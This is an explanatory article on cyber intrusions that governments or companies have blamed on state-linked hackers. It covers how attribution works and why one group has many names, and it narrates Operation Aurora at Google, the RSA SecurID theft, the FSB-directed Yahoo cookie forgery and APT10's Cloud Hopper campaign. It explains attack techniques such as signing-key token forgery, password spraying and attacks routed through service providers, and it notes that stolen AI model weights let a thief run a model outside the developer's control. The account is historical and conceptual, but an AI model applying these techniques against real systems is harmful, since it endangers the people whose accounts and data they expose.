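# State-attributed cyber intrusions into AI developers and major technology firms

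## What is a state-attributed intrusion, and how is one attributed?

A state-attributed intrusion is a break-in to computer systems that has been publicly blamed on a state, or on hackers working for one, by a government, by a company or through a documented leak. Technology companies have been regular targets since at least 2009. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and many of their suppliers have suffered such intrusions, and hackers linked to governments have more recently begun to reach companies that develop artificial intelligence. The intruders work over networks, often from another continent, and the victim may not notice them for months. An attribution is an accusation, and the amount of evidence behind it varies greatly from case to case.

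### What a technology firm holds

Technology firms appeal to spy agencies in large part because the firms have the means of getting into other people's computers.

Some of that value lies in source code, the text of the firm's programs, which the firm keeps in a source code repository. An intruder who can read the code can search it for flaws and for passwords and keys that programmers have carelessly left in it. Signing keys, the secret numbers a firm uses to mark software or logins as genuine, are even more valuable, as a worked example below will show. Staff email can reveal what the firm's security team knows about the intruders. Customers' data may include the correspondence of officials or dissidents, as well as passwords and keys (known as "secrets") that customers have pasted into support requests.

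Attackers often use stolen material of this kind in later intrusions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *COLD RELIC* (2026) traced the compromise of an American organization to a Russia-linked group and found that data stolen in 2025 had helped the attackers get in.

An AI developer has one more asset, the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A copy of the weights is a copy of the model. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but a thief who obtained the weights could run the model without training it, on private machines outside the developer's control.

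Exfiltration is the copying of data out of a victim's network. Because the original stays in place, a company may know that an intruder opened a repository but be unable to tell whether the intruder copied it.

### A login, and three ways to steal it

Suppose Maria's employer keeps its email with a cloud provider. Maria logs in with a password and a code from a phone, and the provider's login server checks both. The server then writes a short statement that the bearer is Maria and may read Maria's mailbox until six in the evening. It adds a signature, which is a number computed from the statement and the provider's secret signing key. The signed statement is called an authentication token, and Maria's browser sends it in place of the password with every request for mail. The mail server checks the signature with a public key that matches the secret one, and opens the mailbox if the signature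 is valid and the token has not expired.

A thief who steals Maria's token can open one mailbox without her password or phone, because the login has already happened. The token works only for that mailbox and expires at six. If the thief had only her password, he would still need the phone code, and Maria could change the password.

A thief with the signing key can write the statement himself, naming Maria, the chief executive or anybody else whose mail server trusts that key, and can set any expiry time. The forged signature is mathematically as valid as a real one. Changing passwords does not help because the thief never logs in, which also means the login server has no record of a login. If the provider protects ten thousand mailboxes with one key, the thief can open all of them until the provider retires the key.

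Intruders often begin with password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Trying one seasonal password on five thousand accounts causes at most one failed login on each, too few to lock any of them, and succeeds if a single employee uses that password. Intruders can also take over an OAuth application, a program with standing permission to act on accounts or data without the user's password, such as a calendar tool that reads a user's mail. They can then keep the program's access after the user changes the password. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix, so victims have no update to install. In a supply-chain compromise, the intruder tampers with software or services that the victims trust, and the victims install the tampered version themselves.

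Patient intruders try to stay inside after they break in, and the time between entry and discovery is called dwell time. *From Concealment to Exposure* (Avgetidis, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2025) reports that dwell times are significantly longer for "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for sophisticated, long-lived and often state-backed intrusions, than for ordinary ones. Long dwell times also make the later investigation harder, because companies routinely delete old activity logs.

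### Linking an intrusion to a group

Investigators usually begin by checking whether the intruders belong to a known threat actor, a set of hackers tracked as one group. The practitioner's guide *Six signals for threat attribution* sorts the evidence into the choice of victim, the intent behind that choice, working methods, tools, traces of identity, and infrastructure (the servers and internet addresses the intruders use).

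Much of the evidence for attribution comes from servers and malware (malicious software). *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) recounts that after the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, analysts found malware, domain names and internet addresses that matched earlier North Korean campaigns. Programmers also reuse their own code. Agent.BTZ, a program used against the US Department of Defense in 2008, shares a good deal of code with Snake, a later tool of the Russian group Turla. The choice of targets further narrows the list of suspects. A group that reads exiled activists' email but ignores their bank accounts is probably not motivated by money.

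All of these clues can mislead, and some intruders plant false ones. Officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, did so when they attacked the computer systems of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. But they also reused infrastructure from earlier operations, and according to *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, such mistakes exposed them.

Many hacking groups have no recorded behavior that sets them apart, although many analysts have hoped that habits would identify a group more reliably than its servers, which an intruder can replace in minutes. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) compared the groups listed in two public catalogues. In the smaller one, ATT&CK, which the nonprofit MITRE maintains, only 34% of 152 groups had a technique that no other listed group used, while 73% had a unique program. In Malpedia, which lists 800 groups,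 only 24% had a unique program. Merging the catalogues and adding the software flaws each group had exploited, plus further techniques from thousands of published reports, still left 64% of the 807 groups with no unique behavior.

Much of the apparent uniqueness came from comparing too few groups. The study counted only single behaviors, though, and a combination of common ones might still identify a group. Its results are also weakest for obscure groups, because published reports concentrate on notorious ones. Still, a match on one tool or technique proves little, and a case is much stronger when servers, code and targets all point to the same group.

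Governments can add evidence that no company has, such as intercepted messages, informants and access to the intruders' own machines. According to *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016), monitoring already in place on networks that the attackers might use reportedly contributed to the attribution in the Sony case.

### From a group to a government

Investigators can know which group broke in without knowing who sent it. Lin distinguishes three meanings of attribution: identifying the machine the attack came from, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible.

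A hypothetical case shows how far apart the answers can be. Someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas owned by Karen, who is eighty-four. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, has taken over her machine from Greece without her knowledge. The group's leader is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). Two weeks before the attack, Ivan complained to this friend over dinner about some activity at a facility in San Francisco, but neither of them mentioned computers.

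Technical evidence might lead investigators from San Francisco to Arkansas and on to the machine in Greece, but it could not prove that George was typing, since somebody else might have stolen his login. In Lin's version, the malware on Karen's computer is of a kind that mostly Chinese hackers have used, which would direct suspicion toward Beijing and away from Ivan. The dinner is not recorded on any computer, and even if an informant reported it, someone would still have to make a legal and political judgment about whether a complaint between friends makes the Russian state responsible.

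Companies often don't make that judgment themselves. Microsoft describes the group it calls Midnight Blizzard as based in Russia, and credits the US and UK governments with identifying it as the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. This division of labor is sensible because a company can see many attacks on its customers but can rarely see who orders them. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution, often with help from private firms, and that much significant activity is now attributed.

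### Five bases for a public accusation

Outsiders see little of this work. They see an accusation, which rests on one or more of five bases.

An indictment or a sanction carries legal weight. American prosecutors, for example, charged two FSB officers over a break-in at Yahoo. An indictment names individuals and describes what each allegedly did, and a grand jury has to approve it, so it tends to be the most detailed accusation. Its main weakness is that the accused officers stay in their own country, so no defense lawyer tests the evidence. Sanctions do not require a criminal trial. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, recorded sanctions on Russian hackers in July 2026.

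A government that publicly blames another state stakes its own reputation on the claim without going to court. In April 2021, the US and UK governments blamed the SVR for the compromise of SolarWinds, an American software supplier. The evidence behind such statements usually stays secret. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* describes how, after US agencies accused Russia of interfering in the 2016 election, a follow-up report contained little forensic evidence, and the details presumably went into a classified version of the intelligence agencies' assessment.

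Politics also affects when governments name an attacker. C4ISRNET's *Why the government will publicly name the hackers who attack the US* (2018) reported that new US strategies called for more public attribution to deter and embarrass adversaries. Other governments may prefer silence, and Kuehn (2023) treats disclosure as a strategic choice that depends on what the accuser hopes to gain. A public accusation can take years. CERT-EU reported that the EU did not formally attribute a 2019–2020 attack on Austria's foreign ministry to Turla until July 2026. The absence of an official accusation is therefore weak evidence that no state was involved.

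Company assessments come faster and often include more technical detail. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that hackers who had misused its Claude model in an espionage campaign matched Midnight Blizzard (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). Anthropic also published technical traces that other firms could look for. But a company sees only part of any campaign, and its conclusion may rely on another company's work. Anthropic, for example, cited an investigation by Microsoft.

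When a company attributes an intrusion into its own systems, it controls most of the evidence and has a reputation to protect. The United States had a partial remedy in the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyber incidents, including the 2023 theft of government email with a stolen Microsoft key.

Leaked documents can show an operation from the attacker's side. The best-known examples are the files that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave to journalists in 2013. They are the main public evidence for several American and British operations against technology firms. But leaks are incomplete, and an internal slide may contain a plan or a boast without showing what the agency achieved.

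Some attributions come from unnamed sources, and readers cannot judge what those sources have seen or why they are talking. In December 2020 the Washington Post cited unnamed sources in attributing the SolarWinds compromise to the SVR. The official statement four months later made the same attribution, but readers had no way of knowing in December that it would.

Accused governments usually deny involvement, as Russia did over SolarWinds. These denials are weak evidence, because guilty and innocent governments would say much the same thing. The complaint that accusers withhold their evidence deserves more attention. A joint American and Chinese study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has one chapter on the legal problems of poorly substantiated accusations and another on a Chinese view of attribution (Levite, Lu et al., 2022).

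### Why one group has many names

Midnight Blizzard, Nobelium, APT29 and Cozy Bear are names for the same threat actor. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue lists fourteen other names for APT29. Zettl-Schabath, Bund and colleagues profiled the group for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents and traced many of the names to the companies that use them, including CozyDuke at F-Secure, Cloaked Ursa at Palo Alto Networks and Fritillary at Symantec.

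| Name | Who uses it | What the name indicates |
|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Mandiant, a security firm that Google bought in 2022 | A number in a list of "advanced persistent threats" |
| Cozy Bear | CrowdStrike, a security firm | "Bear" stands for Russia |
| Nobelium | Microsoft, until April 2023 | A chemical element, with no hint of the country |
| Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft, since April 2023 | "Blizzard" stands for Russia |
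| Ice Relic | Google, since July 2026 | "Relic" stands for Russia |

This happens mainly because each firm builds its groups from the intrusions it has seen itself, though marketing may also play some part. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) explains that no two organizations have the same view of the threats, so exact equivalence between their groups is rarely possible. A single group at one firm may be two groups at another.

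Researchers may also rename a group as they gather more evidence. Mandiant first tracked the SolarWinds intruders as UNC2452 ("UNC" stands for "uncategorized") and didn't merge them into APT29 until 2022, a year after the US and UK governments had attributed the intrusion to the SVR. Microsoft similarly uses "Storm" and a four-digit number as a temporary name for new or poorly understood clusters of activity. The hackers who used the stolen Microsoft key in 2023 first became publicly known as Storm-0558.

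In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike began publishing a table that matches their names for the same threat actors. Microsoft said in *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* that it was not trying to create a single standard, and CrowdStrike doubted that one was possible. Google introduced its new names in July 2026.

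## What did the Operation Aurora attackers take from Google?

Google has confirmed that intruders stole intellectual property from it in 2009 and saw limited details of two Gmail accounts. Unnamed sources later told journalists that the intruders had also copied the code of Google's login system and opened a database of American surveillance orders. The first of these reports is very likely true, and the second is plausible but still rests on anonymous officials.

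The attackers targeted more than twenty other companies in the same campaign. McAfee, an American security firm, called it Operation Aurora, and Sophos traces the name to file paths that the attackers' programmers left in the malware.

### From a chat message to the source code

The most detailed account of the break-in comes from one person with knowledge of Google's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously to John Markoff of the New York Times. The Deccan Herald reprinted Markoff's April 2010 article. According to this source, a Google employee in China clicked on a link in a Microsoft Messenger message and landed on a web page that the intruders had prepared.

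The page exploited a zero-day flaw in Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser. According to McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"*, loading the page on a vulnerable Windows computer was enough for a script to exploit the flaw. Microsoft had known about it for months. According to Cybereason's *Malicious Life Podcast*, an Israeli researcher reported it privately in August 2009. Microsoft confirmed the flaw a month later and scheduled the patch for about half a year after that.

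Several security experts at first blamed Adobe's software. iTnews' *Adobe hit by Chinese Google attack* (2010) quoted the research chief of F-Secure, a Finnish security firm, who believed that the attackers had emailed PDF files to exploit it. Adobe's security team replied that the attackers had got in through the Internet Explorer flaw. Liston (2010), who had also suspected a malicious PDF, accepted this correction in *Clearing some things up about Adobe*. Adobe had an interest in clearing its product, but McAfee's analysis also pointed to the browser.

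From the employee's computer, the intruders reached the machines of a group of software developers at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Markoff's source said the intruders seemed to know the developers' names already. They had access to Moma, an internal directory of what each Google employee works on, and may have used it to pick their targets. They then gained control of the developers' source code repository and copied software from it to computers owned by Rackspace, a Texas web-hosting company that did not know about the transfer. No public account traces the stolen code any further.

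Source code repositories of this kind were often poorly protected. In CRN's *RSA: Aurora Hackers Targeted Google Source Code*, McAfee's chief technology officer, George Kurtz, complained that many companies guarded their financial systems closely but left their code "broadly accessible" to anyone already inside the network. An intruder who got into the repository could copy, alter or add to the code. CIO quoted Kurtz as saying that most companies kept few logs of activity around their code, which would make it hard to determine later what a thief had copied.

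McAfee also examined Perforce, the program Google used to manage its code, and found that it sent passwords across the network unencrypted and let anonymous users create accounts. CRN linked these weaknesses to the Aurora break-ins, but that link is doubtful. CIO reported that they had little to do with the attacks. Perforce (2010) replied that McAfee had tested a trial version with many security settings switched off, and had not determined that the weaknesses played any part. The company was defending its product, but its argument fits McAfee's account of the attacks, in which the intruders posed as legitimate users. Someone who controls a developer's computer can read whatever that developer can read, without needing a flaw in the repository.

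It is unclear how long the intruders were inside Google. Markoff's source said the theft of the login code took less than two days in December 2009. But former officials told the Washington Post that the hackers had been in Google's servers for at least a year (Nakashima, 2013, *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data*). Both accounts could be right if a quick theft came at the end of a long stay. At another Silicon Valley company, Markoff's source said, investigators found signs of intrusions going back more than two years.

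### What Google confirmed

Google detected the attack in mid-December 2009. Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced it on January 12, 2010, in the blog post *A new approach to China* (2010). The post described a "highly sophisticated and targeted attack" from China that led to the theft of intellectual property. It did not specify what was stolen, although Nakashima later wrote that it had named the source code of Google's search engine.

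The post also reported that at least twenty other large companies, in industries from finance to chemicals, had been targets. It said Google had evidence that a primary goal was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but believed the attackers had failed. They appeared to have entered only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account information, such as the date the account was created, but not the text of any email.

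Google also discovered that outsiders were routinely reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of people in the United States, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China. It described this as separate from the attack on its own network. The outsiders had most likely tricked these users into revealing their passwords or infected their computers with malware.

One affected user was Tenzin Seldon, a 20-year-old Tibetan activist studying at Stanford. *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* (Helft and Markoff, 2010) reports that Google told her someone in China had broken into her account, and that the company asked to examine her laptop. Google found no malware on the laptop but confirmed that somebody had entered the account. Well-known activists in China also came forward, saying that the problem went back much further than Google's announcement, and some blamed the authorities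 (Branigan, 2010, *Accounts invaded, computers infected*).

Google wrote its statement about a month into the investigation, and its view of the attackers' goals may have been too narrow. If the attackers also copied the login code and looked up surveillance orders, they wanted more than activists' email.

### The code for the login system

Markoff's source identified the stolen software as Gaia, the system that checks passwords for almost all of Google's services. Like the login server in the earlier example with Maria, Gaia lets a person log in once and then use Gmail, business applications and other services without logging in again. Google had described it publicly only once, at a technical conference four years earlier.

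The intruders took the code of Google's login system but do not appear to have stolen any Gmail passwords. They could, however, study the code for weaknesses that Google's engineers had missed. Kurtz warned that a repository may also contain a record of known flaws that the company has not yet fixed.

Some experts worried that the intruders had planned to plant a secret back door in Gaia and let Google install it in its own data centers. Independent specialists told Markoff that this would have been very difficult, especially once Google knew about the theft. Google quickly began changing its security. Nobody has shown publicly that the thieves used what they learned from the code.

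Google's executives declined to comment on Markoff's article, but fourteen years later the company gave an official inquiry an account that supports it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) drew on a briefing from Google about the group believed to have carried out Aurora. The group had tried to find out where companies kept the source code for account logins, which engineers worked on it, and how companies deployed their login systems. It had also tried to learn where they stored the cryptographic keys for login cookies, the tokens a browser keeps after a user logs in.

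This matches the account that the intruders arrived with a list of Gaia developers. The interest in keys also suggests why the code was worth stealing, since reading it would help a thief find such a key and forge tokens with it. For spies who wanted to read activists' mail, forged tokens would have been much more useful than passwords stolen one at a time.

The attackers very likely stole the Gaia code. Google has confirmed a theft of intellectual property, an insider has said that the property was login code, and Google has said that the same group looked for login code. However, the Board's review does not mention Gaia by name or report that the group obtained any of Google's keys.

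### The surveillance orders

American courts can order Google to hand over a suspect's email or monitor an account, and Google has to keep track of these orders. Within weeks of the announcement, rumors began that the intruders had got into the part of the company that handles them. Macworld cited an unnamed source who believed they had entered a system Google used to comply with search warrants. The security expert Bruce Schneier based an essay on the claim, but later acknowledged in *More Details on the Chinese Attack Against Google* that nobody had confirmed it.

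A fuller account appeared in May 2013, when current and former US officials described the breach to Nakashima. They said Google's technicians discovered, while responding to the intrusion, that the hackers had also opened a database with years of information about surveillance orders. It covered thousands of orders that judges around the country had issued in law enforcement cases. The most sensitive orders, which are classified, came from the court that approves surveillance of spies, diplomats and terrorism suspects under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

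If such a list included the Gmail account of a Chinese agent in the United States, Beijing would learn that the FBI was watching that agent. It could then bring the agent home and destroy evidence, or leave the agent in place and feed false information to the Americans.

According to the same officials, Google did not disclose this breach publicly but alerted the FBI, whose director briefed President Obama. An FBI agent who worked on Chinese espionage traveled to Mountain View to investigate, but Google refused access because it had no guarantees about the scope of the investigation. The two sides argued for months over whether the government could see Google's technical logs. The officials did not know how much the hackers had learned. The FBI checked, among other things, whether people under surveillance had switched to other means of communication, and found no damage to national security.

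The story is more credible than the 2010 rumor because several officials described specific events, such as the briefing and the quarrel over the logs, that many people in government would have known about. But Google and the FBI declined to comment, and the article made a mistake about Drummond's post, so it is not reliable on every detail.

One apparent confirmation was secondhand. In April 2013 David Aucsmith, a senior director at Microsoft, told a conference that attackers had been looking for Microsoft accounts under lawful wiretap orders, and called this "brilliant counterintelligence". Microsoft then disputed that the campaign had compromised its servers. Aucsmith explained, in iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring*, that he should have said he was relying on what he had read about Aurora. He had read that the intruders entered through Google's system for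 search warrants, so he may have been repeating the 2010 rumor.

Schwartz (2013), in *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation*, treated the officials' account and Aucsmith's original remarks as proof of the whole attack's purpose, but this evidence doesn't establish it. Even if the hackers opened the database, they may have come for the login code or the activists' mail and found the surveillance orders along the way.

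### Which other companies were attacked?

Google counted at least 20 other targets, and independent researchers told Helft and Markoff there were at least 34. Most of the targets never spoke publicly about the attack.

Adobe disclosed an attack the same day Google did. In a statement that Threatpost (2010) reproduced, it said that it had learned on January 2 of a "sophisticated, coordinated attack" on corporate networks at Adobe and other companies. It had no evidence that the attackers had compromised sensitive information. Adobe at first did not know whether the attack was related to Google's, then told reporters that the two appeared to be related, given the timing, but that it could not yet confirm this. Its security team soon named the same browser flaw that McAfee had found in the Aurora attacks.

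A footnote in the Cyber Safety Review Board's report, citing the Council on Foreign Relations, states that Google alone acknowledged being a victim and publicly blamed China. This is accurate if it means that no other company did both, but not if it means that no other company admitted to an attack, because Adobe disclosed one in a statement that did not mention China.

The same footnote lists Yahoo, Dow Chemical and Morgan Stanley among the companies whose networks the attackers compromised. Schwartz's list of reported targets adds Juniper, Symantec, Northrop Grumman and Rackspace. These lists are not fully reliable, because they mix firms that disclosed an attack with firms that journalists or researchers named. A person with knowledge of the matter told Helft and Markoff that Yahoo did not think it had suffered the same attack as Google. It is also uncertain whether a single operation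 hit all of the companies. People who investigated the break-ins told Markoff they had found similarities but also significant differences, including different malware.

### The case against the Chinese government

Google's post described an attack "originating from China" but did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering it. Readers could easily draw that conclusion, since the post also discussed censorship and the surveillance of dissidents. Villeneuve, a researcher who had studied Chinese online espionage, welcomed the announcement in *Google's New Approach* (2010) but considered the government's role unclear.

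The public technical evidence about who carried out the attacks was weak. Investigators traced them to computers at two campuses in China but acknowledged that the attackers might have hidden their origin. *Report Details Hacks Targeting Google, Others* (Dissent, 2010) quoted the journalist Kim Zetter's finding that the stolen data had gone to internet addresses in Taiwan. Intruders can rent or hijack computers in any country, so neither location shows who was responsible. eWeek called the evidence that the attackers were Chinese "relatively scant".

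Some observers inferred from the skill involved that a state was responsible. The Washington Times (2010) quoted an expert who was sure that a large military or intelligence agency was behind the attack, because few others could plan such an operation. This is not a strong argument, since "patriotic hackers" in China might have had the skill without having orders. Helft and Markoff noted years of reports about such hackers, whose ties to the army were disputed.

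The choice of targets is better evidence of Chinese state involvement. Criminals can sell stolen code, but they have little use for the subject lines in a human rights activist's mailbox, and even less for a list of suspected spies. The Chinese state had good reason to want both. The mailboxes are the stronger evidence because Google itself confirmed the attempts to access them.

In November 2010 WikiLeaks released a large collection of American diplomatic cables. Boulton (2010) reported in *Chinese Government Ordered Hack on Google Servers* that, according to one cable, a Chinese contact told the US embassy in Beijing that the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, had directed the intrusion into Google. Boulton took this as proof, but the cable proves only that the contact made the claim. An outsider cannot judge whether the contact had direct knowledge or was repeating gossip.

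Another document hints that the US government knew more. *Cyber Command was worried that WikiLeaks dump would burn Operation Aurora intel* (Vavra, 2020) describes a report by US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense force, on the damage from the leak. The command feared that the cables would reveal to an adversary that American agencies knew its malware and internet addresses. Vavra took this to suggest that the Pentagon knew who was behind Aurora, but the report is heavily redacted, and the readable parts name neither Aurora nor China.

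Insurance Journal's *Hacker Group in China Linked to Cyberattacks Against U.S. Firms* (2013) reports that Symantec, another American security firm, believed a Chinese group it called Hidden Lynx may have been involved in Aurora, but did not allege that the government was. Google has since linked the Aurora group to the 2011 theft from the security firm RSA and to Storm-0558, which the Cyber Safety Review Board considers affiliated with the Chinese state.

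China has always denied responsibility. In early 2010 its industry ministry called any suggestion of government involvement groundless, and in 2013 an embassy spokesman told Nakashima that China had heard many allegations but seen no hard evidence. The targets and the later links make Chinese state involvement likely, but nobody has publicly proved who ordered the intrusion or who received the stolen code.

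### How Google responded

Google launched a Chinese search site, Google.cn, in January 2006 and agreed to censor its results. In its January 2010 announcement, Google said it was no longer willing to censor them and would discuss with the Chinese government whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine.

The attack was only one reason. The post also cited tighter limits on free speech in China over the previous year, and a former executive told Helft and Markoff about earlier disputes. In 2008, for example, Chinese officials had asked Google to censor its main English-language site as well, and Google had refused.

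The talks failed, and in a second post on March 22, 2010, Google reported that the government regarded self-censorship as a legal requirement and would not negotiate over it. Google stopped censoring that day and redirected Google.cn visitors to an uncensored service in Hong Kong. It planned to keep its research work and some sales staff in mainland China. Presumably to protect its Chinese employees, it stressed that executives in the United States had made all the decisions. The move angered Beijing, according to *Google stops China censorship, Beijing condemns move* (2010).

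Google also changed how its employees reach internal systems. Traditionally, a device gets access to a company's services by being connected to a privileged network (Google, 2019). That helps an intruder who has taken over one employee's computer, because other machines on the network tend to trust it. In 2010, according to Saltonstall (2017), Google began moving its staff off its virtual private network, the encrypted connection that placed remote computers inside the company's network. The new system, BeyondCorp, bases access on the user and device, wherever they are. *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* presents the project as a response to Aurora.

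BeyondCorp would make it harder to reach a repository in California from a computer in China. It would protect less against an intruder who had already taken over the computer of a developer with permission to read the code.

The Cyber Safety Review Board describes a different repair for the login system. Google now relies as far as possible on "stateful" tokens, each of which has a unique number that the login server records in a database when it issues the token. If Maria's provider did this, a thief with the signing key could still forge a token in her name, but the mail server would refuse it because its number would not be in the database. Google also began to replace its signing keys automatically where it could. It shortened the period of validity for tokens that it does not check against a database, which leaves a thief less time to find and steal a key that still works.

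## Which other technology firms did Chinese and Russian state hackers enter before 2020?

In the decade after Operation Aurora, hackers linked to the Chinese or Russian state broke into Yahoo and RSA, a maker of login devices. They also broke into Piriform, the British maker of a popular PC cleaning program, and at least eight large IT service companies, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and IBM. The intruders often went on to reach a company's customers, some of which were technology firms themselves, by using stolen secrets, forged logins or tampered software.

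The evidence about who was responsible is stronger in some cases than in others. American prosecutors have charged named people over the intrusions at Yahoo and the service companies, and the Yahoo case is the most detailed. The RSA attribution is based on statements by officials and companies, and the CCleaner attribution is based on analysis by security firms.

### RSA, 2011: the secrets behind login codes

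RSA's best-known product was SecurID, a small device that displays a new number every minute or so. An employee types the current number when logging in. The device calculates the number from the time and a secret value called a seed, and the employer's login server checks it by doing the same calculation with its own copy of the seed. Anyone else with a copy can produce the employee's codes without the device, but would still need the employee's password or PIN and would have to know which seed belonged to that employee.

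A theft of seeds could therefore affect a great many companies. Dark Reading reported that RSA had more than 70% of the market for two-factor logins and had shipped about 25 million devices. The Register's *RSA breach leaks data for hacking SecurID tokens* (2011) put the number of employees using the tokens at 40 million.

RSA disclosed the intrusion on March 17, 2011. Two weeks later one of its managers, Uri Rivner, explained in a blog post how the attackers got in. They emailed a spreadsheet about a "recruitment plan" to small groups of employees, and one employee opened it. The file exploited a zero-day flaw in Adobe's Flash software and installed a program that let the attackers control the computer. They then gained access to accounts with more privileges and copied files out.

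RSA was much less open about what the attackers had taken. Its executive chairman, Art Coviello, wrote only that they had extracted "certain information" related to SecurID. In *Breach of Trust*, Carr (2011) compared five of the company's statements and found that they gave far too little information about what the attackers took, how much they took, and which customers were affected.

In a second open letter on June 6, Coviello acknowledged that attackers had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, the American defense contractor. Lockheed said that it had stopped the attack and lost no customer, program or employee data. RSA offered many customers new tokens, which is good evidence that the thieves had seeds. Each new token has a new seed, and replacing millions of devices would otherwise have achieved little.

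In October 2011 RSA's executives blamed the SecurID breach on two hacker groups that had not worked together before and were probably funded by a nation-state, according to eWeek's *RSA Blames SecurID Breach on Two Attacker Groups, Unnamed Country* (2011). The executives did not name the country. Keith Alexander, then head of the US National Security Agency, told a Senate committee in March 2012 that it was China, and Google later linked the breach to the group behind Aurora. China was probably responsible, but little of the evidence is public.

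### Yahoo, 2014: forged cookies

The main account of the Yahoo intrusion is *United States of America v. Dmitry Dokuchaev*, an indictment that the US Department of Justice unsealed in March 2017. Prosecutors accused two officers of Russia's FSB, Dmitry Dokuchaev and his superior Igor Sushchin, of directing two criminal hackers, Alexsey Belan and Karim Baratov. Belan was already on the FBI's list of most wanted hackers and had escaped to Russia after he was arrested in Europe in 2013. Prosecutors allege that the FSB officers used him instead of arresting him.

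The intruders entered Yahoo's network in early 2014. HTML Goodies' *Russians Charged in Yahoo Attack* (2017) reported that they began by spear-phishing a "semi-privileged" user at the company, which means sending a deceptive email written for that person. This fits the charge, summarized in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*, that they entered through compromised employee accounts.

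Belan then found Yahoo's User Database, and in November and December 2014 he copied at least part of a backup of it to a computer he controlled. The database contained users' names, recovery email addresses, phone numbers and answers to security questions, along with a cryptographic value called a nonce for each account. Belan also gained access to the Account Management Tool, which Yahoo used to look up and edit individual accounts.

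The group could use these to forge login cookies, which did the same job as Maria's authentication token. To make a cookie outside Yahoo's network, the forger needed the target account's nonce, which was in the stolen database. Loading the cookie into a browser then gave the forger access to the account. The group also ran its own programs on Yahoo's computers to make cookies there. Prosecutors allege that in August 2015 the group stole the source code Yahoo used to make its cookies.

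A user could end the forgers' access by changing the password, though a password change would not stop a thief with a signing key. Yahoo changed the nonce at the same time, so cookies made with the old nonce stopped working. The group failed to enter accounts whose users had changed their passwords after the theft, but succeeded where the password was still the same. This pattern let investigators link the forged cookies to the copy of the database from early November 2014.

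The group also used the database to choose its targets. The Account Management Tool could display a particular account but could not search the text of all accounts. With the stolen copy of the database, the group could search for every user whose recovery address belonged to a particular company and who therefore probably worked there. It could then look up the user's account in the tool and forge a cookie for it.

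The group stole data about more than 500 million accounts but used forged cookies to read the contents of only about 6,500. Separately, between March and July 2015, Belan forged cookies in bulk for more than 30 million accounts and used them to collect the users' contacts for a spam scheme. According to the indictment, this was part of his efforts to enrich himself. He also searched mailboxes for gift cards and credit card numbers, and redirected people who searched Yahoo for erectile dysfunction drugs to an online pharmacy that paid him commission.

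Many of the 6,500 accounts were of obvious interest to a Russian intelligence service, such as those of Russian journalists, officials from neighboring countries, and American diplomatic, military and White House staff. Others belonged to employees of technology companies whose networks the group wanted to enter. In February 2016 Dokuchaev opened the accounts of three officers of an American cloud storage company. Belan searched the mailbox of an officer at another American technology firm for the company's name together with "password" and for "VPN" (virtual private network). Prosecutors do not allege in these passages that the group later entered either company's network.

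When a target had an account elsewhere, Dokuchaev gave the job to Baratov, who lived in Canada. He asked Baratov to break into at least 80 accounts, including at least 50 at Google, and generally paid him about $100 for each success. Baratov used techniques such as spear-phishing and did not need to enter Google's own network.

Yahoo had blamed state-sponsored hackers in September 2016, and SC Media quoted the company as saying the indictment confirmed this. The indictment is unusually specific, describing, for example, how Dokuchaev sent Sushchin a forged cookie and instructions for using it on July 20, 2015. The two officers never stood trial, but police arrested Baratov in Canada in March 2017, and he later pleaded guilty in the United States. His plea supports the account of hacking for hire, though he had no part in the intrusion into Yahoo's network.

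The charges did not identify who was responsible for a separate theft at Yahoo in 2013, which the company then believed had affected one billion accounts (Fortune, 2017).

### Cloud Hopper: from service providers to their clients

From about 2014, a Chinese group known as APT10 ran a campaign called Cloud Hopper, which reached companies through their managed service providers, the firms they pay to run their computers remotely. The group used the passwords that the providers' administrators had for clients' systems, so it could enter through connections the clients already trusted.

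The Reuters investigation *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019) found that APT10 often began by spear-phishing a provider's employees. Once inside, the hackers looked for "jump servers", the computers that connect the provider's network to those of its clients.

According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zhu Hua* (2018), the hackers then installed malware disguised as parts of the operating system and stole administrators' passwords. They used the passwords to control other computers remotely, including clients' machines on which they had installed no malware. They packed the files they wanted into encrypted archives. They often moved one client's data to computers belonging to the provider or another client before sending it to their own servers. Afterward, they usually deleted the stolen files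 from the compromised computers so that investigators could not tell which ones they had taken.

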